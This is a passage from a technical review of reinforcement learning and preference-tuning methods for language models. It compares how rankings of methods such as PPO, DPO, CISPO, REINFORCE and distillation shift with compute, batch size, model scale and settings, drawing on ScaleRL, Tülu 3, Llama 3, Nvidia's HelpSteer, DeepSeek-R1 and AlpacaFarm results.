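Here $C$ is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours, and $R_0$ is the pass rate before training. The asymptote, $A$, is the pass rate the run approaches as compute grows. The midpoint, $C_{\text{mid}}$, is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain. The steepness, $B$, sets how sharply the curve rises around the midpoint. A run that has used four times its midpoint compute has made 89% of its eventual gain if $B = 1.5$ and 98% if $B = 3$.

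An invented example shows how two such curves can cross. Both methods start at a pass rate of 0.30 and have a steepness of 1.5. Method A has an asymptote of 0.50 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, while Method B has an asymptote of 0.61 and a midpoint of 3,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 3,500 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
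| 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

A team that stopped at 2,000 GPU-hours would choose method A. Repeating the runs with more seeds would only make the team more confident, because A is better at that point.

When $C$ is far below the midpoint, the gain is approximately $(A - R_0)(C/C_{\text{mid}})^B$. If two methods have the same starting point and steepness, the method with the larger $(A - R_0)/C_{\text{mid}}^B$ leads early, and the method with the larger $A$ leads eventually. At the very start of this example, method A's gain is about 3.4 times method B's.

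### Crossings in the real runs

Larger batches and longer responses both slowed ScaleRL's early progress but raised its asymptote. The table gives the fitted parameters for three runs of the 8B model. The last three columns are calculated from those parameters with the formula, assuming a starting pass rate of 0.30.

| Run | Asymptote | Steepness | Midpoint | Pass rate at 4,000 GPU-hours | At 16,000 | At 100,000 |
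|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (768 responses per update, up to 14,000 tokens each) | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 2,048 responses per update | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per response | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

On these curves, the run with longer responses overtakes the standard one at about 35,000 GPU-hours, and the run with larger batches overtakes it at about 38,000. If the starting pass rate were between 0.2 and 0.4, both crossings would fall between 28,000 and 45,000 GPU-hours. Someone comparing the runs at 16,000 GPU-hours, far more than most research groups can afford, would still have picked the setting with the lower asymptote.

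Larger batches don't always cause a crossing. A run with 512 responses per update had an asymptote of 0.605 and a midpoint of 2,818, so it was slightly slower than the standard run and no better in the end.

Khatri and colleagues also rebuilt four published recipes, which they name after DeepSeek, Qwen 2.5, Magistral and MiniMax-M1, and trained the same 8B model with each. ScaleRL reached the highest asymptote, 0.61. They cite this comparison as evidence that a method can look better with little compute and do worse with a lot. But they had chosen ScaleRL's components on the same model and dataset, while the other recipes mostly kept settings their developers had chosen elsewhere. The comparison therefore favors ScaleRL, just as the early comparisons with lightly tuned PPO favored DPO.

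A method can also fall behind because its training breaks down. The DeepSeek recipe, which uses GRPO, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more of its responses were cut off at the length limit. A fitted sigmoid curve can't predict this instability because it can only rise. The share of cut-off responses is a more useful warning sign. Runs with 768 responses per update typically became unstable when 10% to 15% of responses were cut off. In the 8B ScaleRL runs, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training.

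### Which choices raise the asymptote

The team first tested changes to a basic recipe, which resembled GRPO without a KL penalty. They then combined the best options into ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The two kinds of test give different answers:

| Choice | Effect on the basic recipe | Effect of reversing it in ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO loss instead of DAPO loss | Much higher asymptote | Similar asymptote, slower training |
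| 32-bit arithmetic in the final layer | Asymptote rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little change at 8B |
| Ignoring problems whose responses all earn the same reward | Higher asymptote | Similar asymptote |
| Averaging the loss over each prompt's responses | Highest asymptote of three options | Similar asymptote |
| Normalizing advantages over the whole batch | Little change | Similar asymptote |
| Updating the generating model continuously | Similar asymptote, much faster training | Similar asymptote |

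DAPO is a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit, and CISPO changes how clipping works. The 32-bit arithmetic matters because one program generates the responses and another trains on them, and rounding makes the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. This distorts the probability ratio in the loss. Continuous updating keeps the generating GPUs busy and sends them new weights even in the middle of a response.

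The results differ partly because the choices address some of the same problems. CISPO is less sensitive to errors in the ratio than DAPO, so 32-bit arithmetic helps less in a recipe that already uses CISPO. The benefit can also depend on the model. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic made little difference to ScaleRL at 8B but improved it on Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses only part of its network for each token.

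Another reason may be that the first tests were short. The team ran them for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours and extended some stable ones to about 7,000, which covers so little of the curve that the estimated asymptote is much less certain than one from a long run. For example, a curve with an asymptote of 0.70, a steepness of 1.56 and a midpoint of 3,550 stays within about 0.006 of the standard ScaleRL curve between 1,500 and 4,000 GPU-hours if both start at 0.30, but the two are 0.06 apart by 16,000. Random variation in the sampled answers can shift a single evaluation by about 0.004, even before any variation in training.

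The evidence for raising the asymptote is strongest for larger batches, longer responses and a larger model. Scout, the larger model, had an asymptote of 0.71 and passed the 8B model's performance with one sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Raising DAPO's upper clipping limit first increased the asymptote and then lowered it, so a bad choice of this seemingly minor setting could leave DAPO permanently behind another method.

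### How well the curve predicts later results

Khatri and colleagues ran ScaleRL three times to estimate the error in the fitted asymptotes. The asymptotes varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, so the researchers treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise. The gain of 0.035 from larger batches or longer responses is above that threshold. But three runs is a small sample, and all three used the stable final recipe, so the threshold may be too low for less stable methods.

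The longest test ran for 100,000 GPU-hours on the 8B model with 2,048 responses per update. A curve fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicted an asymptote of 0.645 for the pass rate, and the second half of the run followed the curve closely. A power law, the usual choice for predicting pretraining results, gave an impossible asymptote of 1.0 when the team fitted it to the same data.

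This was an easier test than the size of the run suggests. With a starting pass rate of 0.30, the sigmoid gives about 0.62 at 50,000 GPU-hours and 0.64 at 100,000. The predicted rise is smaller than the error margin, so a forecast of no further improvement would also have been nearly right. On Scout, the team fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and successfully predicted results up to 45,000, a range with more improvement left to predict.

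The test with longer responses is more relevant to rank reversals. The team fitted its curve halfway through the run and correctly predicted the higher scores that followed. In principle, developers can use this method to predict when one run will overtake another, provided that both remain stable.

However, the method can't make the comparisons that use the least compute reliable. The team started most fits only after about 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass over the training problems, because early results often don't follow the curve. Li's runs took about 235 GPU-hours in total. His models were smaller, so they got through more training per hour, but nobody has shown when a 1.5B model's curve becomes predictable.

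The curve also predicts performance only on problems like those in training. On outside benchmarks, runs with smaller batches stopped improving early, while their pass rates on the held-back problems were still rising. The run with 2,048 responses per update, which eventually came out ahead, did better on outside benchmarks at every stage, even though its pass rate on the held-back problems rose more slowly. Early in training, the two kinds of test therefore ranked the batch sizes in opposite orders.

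### Why CISPO succeeded in one study and failed in another

ScaleRL uses a loss called CISPO (clipped importance-sampling policy optimization). In Li's study, training with a loss of the same name reduced GSM8K accuracy from 19.6% to 0.15% for the 0.5B model and from 31.2% to 5.2% for the 1.5B model. CISPO might work better on large models than on small ones, but the two implementations also differ in ways that could explain the failure.

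PPO and GRPO drop clipped tokens from the update, but CISPO keeps every token and limits only the weight it receives:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CISPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{sg}\big(\min(\rho_t,\ \varepsilon_{\max})\big)\, A_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

As in PPO, $\rho_t$ is the token's probability ratio and $A_t$ is its advantage. The "sg" (stop-gradient) means the software treats the weight as a fixed number when it calculates the update.

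Swift's *Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO)*, a guide for users of a training library, explains that words such as "wait" and "however" can lead a model to reconsider its reasoning. These words are often improbable at first, so a small increase in probability produces a large ratio. If the probability of "wait" rises from 1% to 2%, the ratio is 2. GRPO with an upper limit of 1.2 would then stop reinforcing the word, while CISPO with a limit of 5 would continue to reinforce it with a weight of 2.

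These are the main differences between the two setups:

| Setting | ScaleRL | Li's study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 8B and larger, after SFT on reasoning | 0.5B and 1.5B Instruct models |
| Lower limit on the weight | 0 | 0.8 |
| Upper limit on the weight | 4, 5 and 8 all worked about equally well | 1.2 |
| Prompts per update | 48 | 8 |
| Responses per prompt | 16 | 4 |
| Maximum length | About 14,000 tokens | 512 tokens |
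| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 |

The lower limit could matter most. Suppose a token appears in a wrong answer and training has already cut its probability to a tenth of the original. ScaleRL's version weights the token by that ratio, 0.1, so the push to lower its probability weakens as the probability falls. A lower limit of 0.8 raises the weight to 0.8, so training pushes the probability down eight times as hard. GRPO would already have stopped pushing. If Li's code applies the limits this way, his version has neither GRPO's cutoff nor ScaleRL's gradual weakening.

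A lower limit isn't a mistake in itself. The version of CISPO that the AI company Thinking Machines documents also has one, which users can set. But the settings in NVIDIA's guide keep the weight between 0 and 6, so in practice they impose only an upper limit, as ScaleRL does.

Li's diagnostics suggest that training went badly wrong. Between 73% and 85% of the probability ratios were outside the clipping range, and the software could not calculate a valid KL divergence. The ratios should all start at 1, so either the models had changed very quickly or the software was calculating the probabilities incorrectly. The diagnostics alone can't show whether the clipping limits caused the problem.

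Model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Li's token-level version of GRPO improved both models with the same learning rate and the same number of responses per prompt. Li writes in the notes for an early release of his framework, oxRL, that the two methods differ by only four lines of code. If that was still true in the study, the problem must come from those lines or from how they interact with the other settings.

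It is also unclear exactly what those lines compute. Li describes CISPO in his paper as a sentence-level method with clipping for each token, but in his later oxRL documentation he describes the usual token-level weight. He also explains in the oxRL FAQ that some of the framework's methods deliberately depart from the reference implementations.

Training the 1.5B model again with limits of 0 and 5 would be an obvious check. It should cost very little, since a run of the token-level GRPO at that size took 2.8 GPU-hours, or about $8 at the price Li quotes. Without it, the two results are poor evidence that CISPO's rank depends on scale. Li didn't run CISPO above 1.5B, and Khatri and colleagues didn't run it below 8B.

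A similar problem arises with GSPO, a loss that uses one probability ratio for the whole response. At 1.5B it scored 39.6% in Li's study, 18 points below the token-level GRPO. In the ScaleRL experiments, GSPO's asymptote was nearly as high as CISPO's, but only after the team found the right order of magnitude for its clipping range. The range from the original GSPO paper was too small for their model. Li doesn't list a clipping range for GSPO, so his result could also reflect a poor setting. At scale, though, several of the ScaleRL team's GSPO runs collapsed midway, and on Scout, restarting from an earlier checkpoint didn't help.

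### Techniques that suit different models

*Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tested common reinforcement learning techniques separately, using models of different sizes and problems of different difficulty. It found that a technique's value depends partly on whether the model has already had alignment training.

Token-level averaging is one example. GRPO normally averages the loss within each response first, so a response of 100 tokens counts as much as one of 900. Averaging over all tokens gives the short response 10% of the influence and the long one 90%. The change helped base models, which have had only pretraining, but made little difference to aligned models. Raising the upper clipping limit, by contrast, helped aligned models explore more varied answers. A researcher who tested these techniques on a base model could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about an Instruct model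 of the same size.

Liu and colleagues combined token-level averaging with a different way of scaling advantages into a simple recipe called Lite PPO. Where GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, Lite PPO uses that of the whole batch:

$$A(x, y_i) = \frac{r(x, y_i) - \mu_{\text{group}}(x)}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}$$

Suppose 15 of 16 responses to a prompt are correct and earn a reward of 1. The group's standard deviation is 0.24, so GRPO gives the wrong response an advantage of −3.9. If the batch's standard deviation is 0.5, Lite PPO gives it −1.9. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation prevents prompts with almost uniform results from having an outsized effect.

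Lite PPO outperformed GRPO and DAPO, which include more techniques. But its two changes are of a kind that Khatri and colleagues found mainly affects training speed. They also note that the Lite PPO study used smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and less compute. Lite PPO's lead might therefore shrink or disappear in a longer run, but neither team tested this.

### The best settings change with compute and difficulty

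Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute. They used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, mostly with GRPO. They measured compute as the total number of responses generated:

$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M$$

Here $B_p$ is the number of problems per update, $n$ is the number of responses per problem, and $M$ is the number of updates. With 32 problems per update and a budget of about one million responses, a run can make 4,096 updates at $n = 8$ but only 64 at $n = 512$.

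Runs with few responses per problem improved quickly and then leveled off, while runs with more responses improved for longer. The best number of responses per problem, $n$, therefore rose with the compute budget before leveling off. On easier problems, with 32 problems per update, the best $n$ reached 512, and using 2,048 gave no further benefit. The team reports the same trend for PPO and CISPO.

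In the ScaleRL study, Khatri and colleagues found little effect when they varied the number of responses per problem from 8 to 32. The asymptotes were between 0.585 and 0.610, with no clear trend. The two results are compatible, because Khatri and colleagues tested a much narrower range and kept the batch size fixed by using fewer problems as they increased the number of responses.

The best settings depended on problem difficulty. Cheng and colleagues defined easy problems as those that the untrained Qwen 2.5 7B model solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, and hard ones as those it solved in at most 6.25%. A KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, gave the best results on the easy problems. On the hard problems, both made training unstable, and removing them gave a higher reward. The model and the algorithm stayed the same, so the data caused the reversal.

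The second difference is that the best number of responses per problem was lower for hard problems than for easy ones. Many of the hard problems gave no correct answers even with many attempts. The team's explanation is that the compute is better used for more updates, which improve the model on problems it can already sometimes solve. The result is surprising at first because more attempts make a rare success easier to find. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 8 attempts include a correct answer in about 8% of cases, and 128 attempts do in 72%.

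The best $n$ on hard problems also depended on the goal. With more responses, the model solved a larger share of problems at least once in four attempts, while with fewer it solved more problems on all four. On easy problems, the pattern was reversed.

A small training set can hide the benefit of generating more responses. With 6,000 easy problems, performance kept improving up to 512 responses per problem. With 500 problems, 256 responses worked best, and 512 led to overfitting and lower scores on new problems.

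## What developers of large models report about their choice of method

Developers sometimes explain their choice of alignment method in technical reports, which cover larger models than most academic comparisons do but don't agree on a ranking. Meta chose DPO over PPO for models of up to 405 billion parameters (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia compared DPO, PPO and REINFORCE on a 70-billion-parameter model and found that REINFORCE did best by a wide margin (*HelpSteer2-Preference*, 2024). Lambert, Morrison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI found PPO and DPO about equally good and chose DPO because it took less compute (*Tülu 3*, 2024). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers a different choice, between reinforcement learning and distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's responses.

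| Report | Methods compared | Model size | Controlled? | Result | Stated reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | DPO, PPO | Not stated | Unclear | DPO better, no scores given | Compute, stability and quality |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | DPO, PPO, REINFORCE | 70B | Partly | 52.9, 58.6 and 85.0 on ArenaHard | Quality |
| Lambert and colleagues | DPO, PPO | Probably 8B | Yes, with little tuning | About level | Compute |
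| *DeepSeek-R1* | Reinforcement learning, distillation | 32B | Same base model, different data | Distillation better on every benchmark | Quality and compute |

Of these comparisons, only Nvidia's tests DPO against PPO on a model known to be large and reports the scores. Other developers chose DPO, but such a choice depends on budget and software as well as on quality.

### Why Meta and the Allen Institute chose DPO

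Meta's developers report that DPO took less compute than PPO on large models and performed better, especially on tests of instruction following. They also wanted to avoid reinforcement learning algorithms that tend to be "less stable and harder to scale". But they give no scores for the comparison between DPO and PPO, and they don't state the size of the model they tested or PPO's settings. In the programming experiments by Xu and colleagues, changing PPO's settings alone moved it from far behind DPO to well ahead, so Meta's result is hard to judge without knowing the settings.

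Meta also modified the original offline form of DPO. It ran six rounds of training and collected new human preferences between its latest models' responses in each round. It ran DPO mainly on the newest batches. It still trained a reward model, which it used to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled responses for the next round of SFT. It also added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2 to the DPO loss, partly to stop the preferred responses from becoming less likely. Meta's choice is therefore evidence for this whole procedure, and only weak evidence for training once on a fixed dataset from other models.

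Lambert and colleagues published more detail. They trained an early version of their model on UltraFeedback with several methods and averaged the scores over a broad set of benchmarks:

| Method | Configurations tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT starting model | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

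Length-normalized DPO keeps DPO's reference model but averages over tokens, as SimPO does:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{h_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{h_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)\right]$$

The team chose this version with $\beta = 5$. For two responses of 500 tokens each, it has the same effect as ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.01$.

Length-normalized DPO was the only method that beat the starting model, but the team also tried it the most times. With the same learning rate and $\beta$, it scored 57.3 after one pass over the data and 53.4 after three. The team ran ordinary DPO only once, with three passes, and it scored 55.2. In the three-pass runs at that learning rate, length-normalized DPO scored between 46.8 and 55.7, so its best run was only 0.5 points higher. The final choice's higher score may come more from the shorter training than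 from the new loss.

Later in development, Lambert and colleagues compared PPO with DPO more carefully. They trained a reward model on DPO's preference data and used the same prompts for PPO. Across eight combinations of KL penalty and learning rate warm-up, PPO's best average was slightly below DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (groups of GPUs), while DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used 14 times as much GPU time. They concluded that "using DPO for preference tuning seems more economical". They had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and acknowledge that more tuning or compute might have put PPO ahead.

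A team with limited compute can have good reason to choose DPO even if PPO produces slightly better models on average. With the GPU time of one PPO run, the team could train 14 DPO models with different data or settings. Suppose the true quality of those models varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the 14 would then be about 0.85 points better than the average one, provided the team can identify it. PPO's mean lead over DPO in the 13B experiments by Ivison and colleagues was smaller, at 0.7 points.

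The choice also rested on a small testbed. The team doesn't state the model size for the PPO comparison, but the run times suggest 8B. They then used DPO at 70B and 405B as well. Its use at 405B is therefore no evidence that DPO beats PPO at that size.

When Meta added the GSM8K and MATH training problems at the end of pretraining, the 8B model's validation scores rose by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the 405B model's scores barely changed. This was a change of pretraining data, not of alignment method, but a developer who had tested it only at 8B would have expected a large gain at 405B.

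### Three methods at 70 billion parameters

The Nvidia team started every method from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and used the same set of about 7,000 human comparisons. Their version of REINFORCE samples four responses to each prompt and subtracts from each reward the average of the other three. For $k$ responses, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, computes each response's advantage by subtracting the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt. If the rewards are 5, 2, 2 and 2, the first response gets an advantage of 3 and each of the others gets −1. RLOO resembles GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and neither method uses a value network.

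The table shows only the DPO variant, out of the team's three, that scored highest on ArenaHard. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10, AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for length, and compute is in hours on an eight-GPU node.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard | Characters per response | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 | – |
| DPO | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 | 16 |
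| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 | 50 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 | 64 |

REINFORCE's lead over PPO is far too large for judging noise to explain. On AlpacaEval 2 it was 13.8 points, almost six times the standard error. REINFORCE's longer responses may have inflated its ArenaHard score, which has no length adjustment here, but they don't explain the AlpacaEval 2 result. PPO's lead over DPO is less certain, at about three standard errors on ArenaHard and only a little over one on AlpacaEval 2. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

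The team searched more widely for PPO settings than for REINFORCE settings because they found PPO more sensitive, so unequal tuning doesn't explain why PPO lost. Their search ranges allow 75 combinations of settings for PPO, 8 for REINFORCE and 6 for DPO. They suspect PPO did worse because of its value network, since a learned estimate can be biased or unstable, whereas REINFORCE's leave-one-out average is an unbiased baseline. But they didn't test this by changing the baseline alone, and REINFORCE also sampled four times as many responses per training step as PPO.

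DPO was trained only on the comparisons, while the reward model for PPO and REINFORCE was trained first on human helpfulness ratings and then on the comparisons. DPO training was also offline, so it used no fresh responses. The result therefore combines the effects of fresh responses, extra labels and the loss.

Changing the reward model could put PPO behind DPO. When the team repeated the PPO training with an older reward model, which was less accurate on a standard test, PPO's ArenaHard score fell from 58.6 to 49.3. Ordinary DPO trained on the new comparisons scored 52.8. The 3.5-point gap is about twice its standard error, so the change of order is plausible but not certain. When the team trained DPO on the older data too, DPO scored 47.7, slightly below PPO's 49.3.

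In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Nvidia trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with RLOO and cited the 2024 comparison as its reason for not using PPO or DPO. The model's ArenaHard score rose from 62.4 to 87.0. Nvidia didn't repeat the comparison, so the two reports contain only one test of the three methods.

The 2025 results also show how much RLOO depends on its reward model. With two other reward models, the same starting model reached 80.7 and 69.8 on ArenaHard. The training prompts also differed, so the reward model may not explain the whole 17-point spread. Still, a developer who tried RLOO with only the weakest of the three reward models would have seen a gain of 7 points instead of 25.

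### Reinforcement learning and distillation at 32B

DeepSeek's developers compared reinforcement learning with distillation on a mid-sized model, the base version of Qwen 2.5 32B. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems, the model was about level with QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba. For distillation, they trained the same base model to imitate responses from DeepSeek-R1, their much larger reasoning model. The distilled model did better than the one trained with reinforcement learning on every benchmark.

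The DeepSeek-R1 paper concludes that smaller models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning "require enormous computational power and may not even achieve the performance of distillation". This concerns where to spend compute more than which method is better, because distillation gave a 32B model the results of DeepSeek-R1's own reinforcement learning. The comparison favors distillation when a strong teacher already exists, but a developer without one would also have to count the compute needed to train it.

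In a later comparison of released models, however, one trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than a distilled one. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates three models built on Qwen 2.5 32B. The one trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, averaged 93.6%, and the one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.4%. A second reinforcement learning model, from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, averaged 85.1%. The paper suggests that this model's training questions were too easy.

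The two reinforcement learning models differ by 8.5 points, while the better one and the distilled model differ by 2.2. Whether reinforcement learning beats distillation here depends on which run is used for the comparison. The training data also differed, so the studies disagree but don't demonstrate a reversal. DeepSeek's result shows that one long run fell short of distillation, but it doesn't rule out that a better recipe could beat distillation.

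Distillation also helps the largest models less. Meta's developers found that training on coding data from a larger model significantly improved the 8B and 70B models, but training the 405B model on its own coding data didn't help and sometimes made it worse. They then ran the generated programs and used the errors as feedback, which gave the model information it couldn't get from imitating itself. DeepSeek's developers similarly expect that progress beyond today's strongest models may require better base models and more reinforcement learning.

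### Recipes that combine methods

Developers often use several methods in sequence, so one can't rank the methods by what a finished model uses. Lambert and colleagues chose DPO for learning from preferences, but then trained the DPO model with PPO. In this last stage a program checked each response, and a correct one earned a reward of 10. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The table shows scores before and after it:

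| Model | Benchmark average | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 64.4 → 64.8 | 84.3 → 87.6 | 42.0 → 43.7 |
| 70B | 75.9 → 76.0 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 62.3 → 63.0 |
| 405B | 79.6 → 80.7 | 94.2 → 95.5 | 59.9 → 67.3 |

(The 405B average covers a slightly different set of benchmarks.)

The gain on MATH was largest at 405B, but these numbers don't isolate the effect of size. DPO had lowered the 405B model's MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, so nearly half of the 7.4-point gain made up for that loss. At 70B, the policy hardly moved from its starting point, probably because the team used a lower learning rate. They had tried a higher one, but with it the KL divergence could rise sharply and the average score could fall.

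How much PPO contributes as the last stage also depends on the stage before it. In smaller experiments, the team started PPO from both an SFT model and a DPO model. Both reached the same reward on the training problems, but the SFT model drifted further from its starting point, and the stronger starting model usually gave better test results. Removing DPO from the recipe would therefore also change how much PPO contributes.

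Other recipes combine several methods, so choosing between PPO and DPO is only one part of the decision. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute, describes SFT, then preference tuning with a method called Delta Learning, then reinforcement learning, as well as a separate branch that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) cites a 2026 report on Nemotron-Cascade 2, an Nvidia model, whose title includes both "cascade RL" and "multi-domain on-policy distillation". In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own responses and a teacher model supplies the training signal.

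Published results are harder to interpret because developers select or combine models before release. Lambert and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout the last stage and released the 8B checkpoint that did best on MATH and the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. Some of their other 8B runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K, higher than the released model's 87.6%, but did worse on other benchmarks. At each stage, Meta averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings. A released model's score therefore reflects a search over many runs, and readers rarely know how much of that search went to each method.

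### Settings chosen again for each large model

Learning rates for DPO vary widely between developers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) states that the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models needed significantly higher rates than the Tülu 3 recipe used for Llama 3.1. The developers tested five rates at 32B and found $2 \times 10^{-6}$ best, which is ten times the Tülu 3 rate at 70B. Meta used $10^{-5}$ for its 405B model, fifty times that Tülu 3 rate.

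These rates aren't directly comparable, since the data and training lengths differ and Meta and the Tülu 3 team used different versions of the loss. But they make it risky to extrapolate from the Qwen3 models, where the best rate for chat fell as size increased. A developer who used another team's DPO rate to compare DPO with PPO on a new 70B model could easily put DPO at a disadvantage.

Even when Lambert and colleagues kept to one 70B model, the learning rate changed which of two preference data mixes scored higher. At a rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, the first mix scored 72.7 and the second 71.1. At $2 \times 10^{-7}$, the first scored 71.2 and the second 74.4. They give no estimate of variation between runs, so the smaller lead could be noise. But if they had tested only the higher rate, they would have rejected the mix that eventually gave the best result.

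OLMo 2's developers switched from PPO to GRPO for the 32B model, so they no longer needed a reward model for this stage. In the Tülu 3 version of the recipe, PPO's value network started from a reward model, although a program computed the rewards. Not having to train a reward model can be a good reason to use GRPO even if its scores are no higher than PPO's.

### Where the reports conflict with academic results

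Meta's general claim that DPO performed better than PPO contradicts the 2024 results of Xu and colleagues and of Ivison and colleagues, in which PPO usually performed better. Without Meta's scores and settings, we can't tell whether model size, repeated rounds of new data or a weak PPO run caused the difference. The results partly agree on instruction following, though. PPO scored about 3 points below DPO on IFEval in the 13B experiments, and Meta names IFEval as a benchmark where DPO did especially well.

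Nvidia ranked PPO above DPO and Meta ranked DPO above PPO, but the two teams started from different models. Meta applied DPO immediately after SFT. Nvidia started with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained with DPO, and trained it further on a few thousand comparisons between responses from other models. More offline DPO may have had little left to improve. Nvidia's result is therefore better evidence about how to improve a finished model than about which method to use after SFT.

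REINFORCE beat PPO in Nvidia's 70B comparison, as it did in the 2B comparison by Spangher and colleagues. Online DPO roughly matched REINFORCE at 2B, but Nvidia tested only offline DPO, so the large gap between DPO and REINFORCE at 70B doesn't show that DPO falls behind as models grow. Nvidia's best REINFORCE checkpoint came after only 95 steps, and the ranking of methods may not hold in longer runs. The ScaleRL experiments found that methods that led early could fall behind later.

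The Tülu 3 result for PPO conflicts only weakly with the earlier work at the Allen Institute. PPO had a small lead in that work and trailed slightly in Tülu 3, and neither gap is large enough to establish a reversal.

The low SimPO scores in Tülu 3 contrast more sharply with the paper that introduced SimPO, where it beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Lambert and colleagues used $\beta$ values of 2 and 10, so the very small $\beta$ in Li's study can't explain their result. Their average covers knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety as well as chat. In the original experiments, SimPO lowered GSM8K scores while improving chat results. SimPO could therefore score higher than DPO on chat but lower on the broader average that a developer cares about.

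## When small-scale rankings have carried over, and how that was checked

The Allen Institute chose DPO for its 405-billion-parameter model after a comparison with PPO that it probably ran at 8B. Teams often rely on a small-scale comparison without checking it at full scale, because the check requires the large-scale comparison they were trying to avoid. A few teams have run both, with encouraging results, though only one of these studies ranks alignment methods, and it kept the model size fixed.

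### Simulated and human feedback

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested a cheap substitute for human feedback. They trained and judged models with preferences from language models, did the same with preferences from people, and compared the two rankings. They trained only versions of LLaMA 7B and scored models by their win rate against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 instructions.

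The simulation used 13 artificial annotators, built from several commercial language models and prompts. For the training data, the team also flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate the inconsistency of human annotators. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, compared with $300 for a thousand human ones.

| System | Simulated training and judging | Human training and judging |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
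| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (SFT on best-of-$n$ responses) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Further SFT on preferred responses | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two orders had a rank correlation of 0.98 across 11 systems. But these included GPT-4 and the original LLaMA 7B, which are so far apart that almost any evaluation would rank them correctly. Among the six systems in the table, the correlation was 0.94, with only the two SFT models swapped. The four systems that used preference data were in the same order both times, which would happen by chance 1 time in 24.

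DPO tied with PPO in the simulation, at 46.8%, but the team didn't train it on human feedback. They also left out of the human test two other methods that had done badly in development. The experiment therefore couldn't have shown that the simulation had wrongly ruled out a method that works with people, which is the kind of mistake a developer would most want to know about.

The random label flips mattered. A single GPT-4 prompt without them agreed with people at least as often as the 13 annotators did, but it gave the wrong ranking, with best-of-1024 far ahead of PPO. It also failed to reproduce the over-optimization that appeared with both the human labels and the noisy simulated ones. The team attributes over-optimization to inconsistent labels, which make the reward model worse, so methods that optimize heavily against it eventually produce worse outputs. A testbed whose labels are more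 consistent than people's can therefore favor the wrong method.

The simulation was also much better at ranking methods than at producing good models. When people judged the outputs, the PPO model trained on noisy simulated labels won 43% of comparisons, compared with 44% for the SFT model it started from and 55% for PPO trained on human labels.

Both halves of the experiment used 7B models, so the high correlation is evidence about replacing human feedback but not about increasing model size.

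### Ranking pretraining datasets with small models

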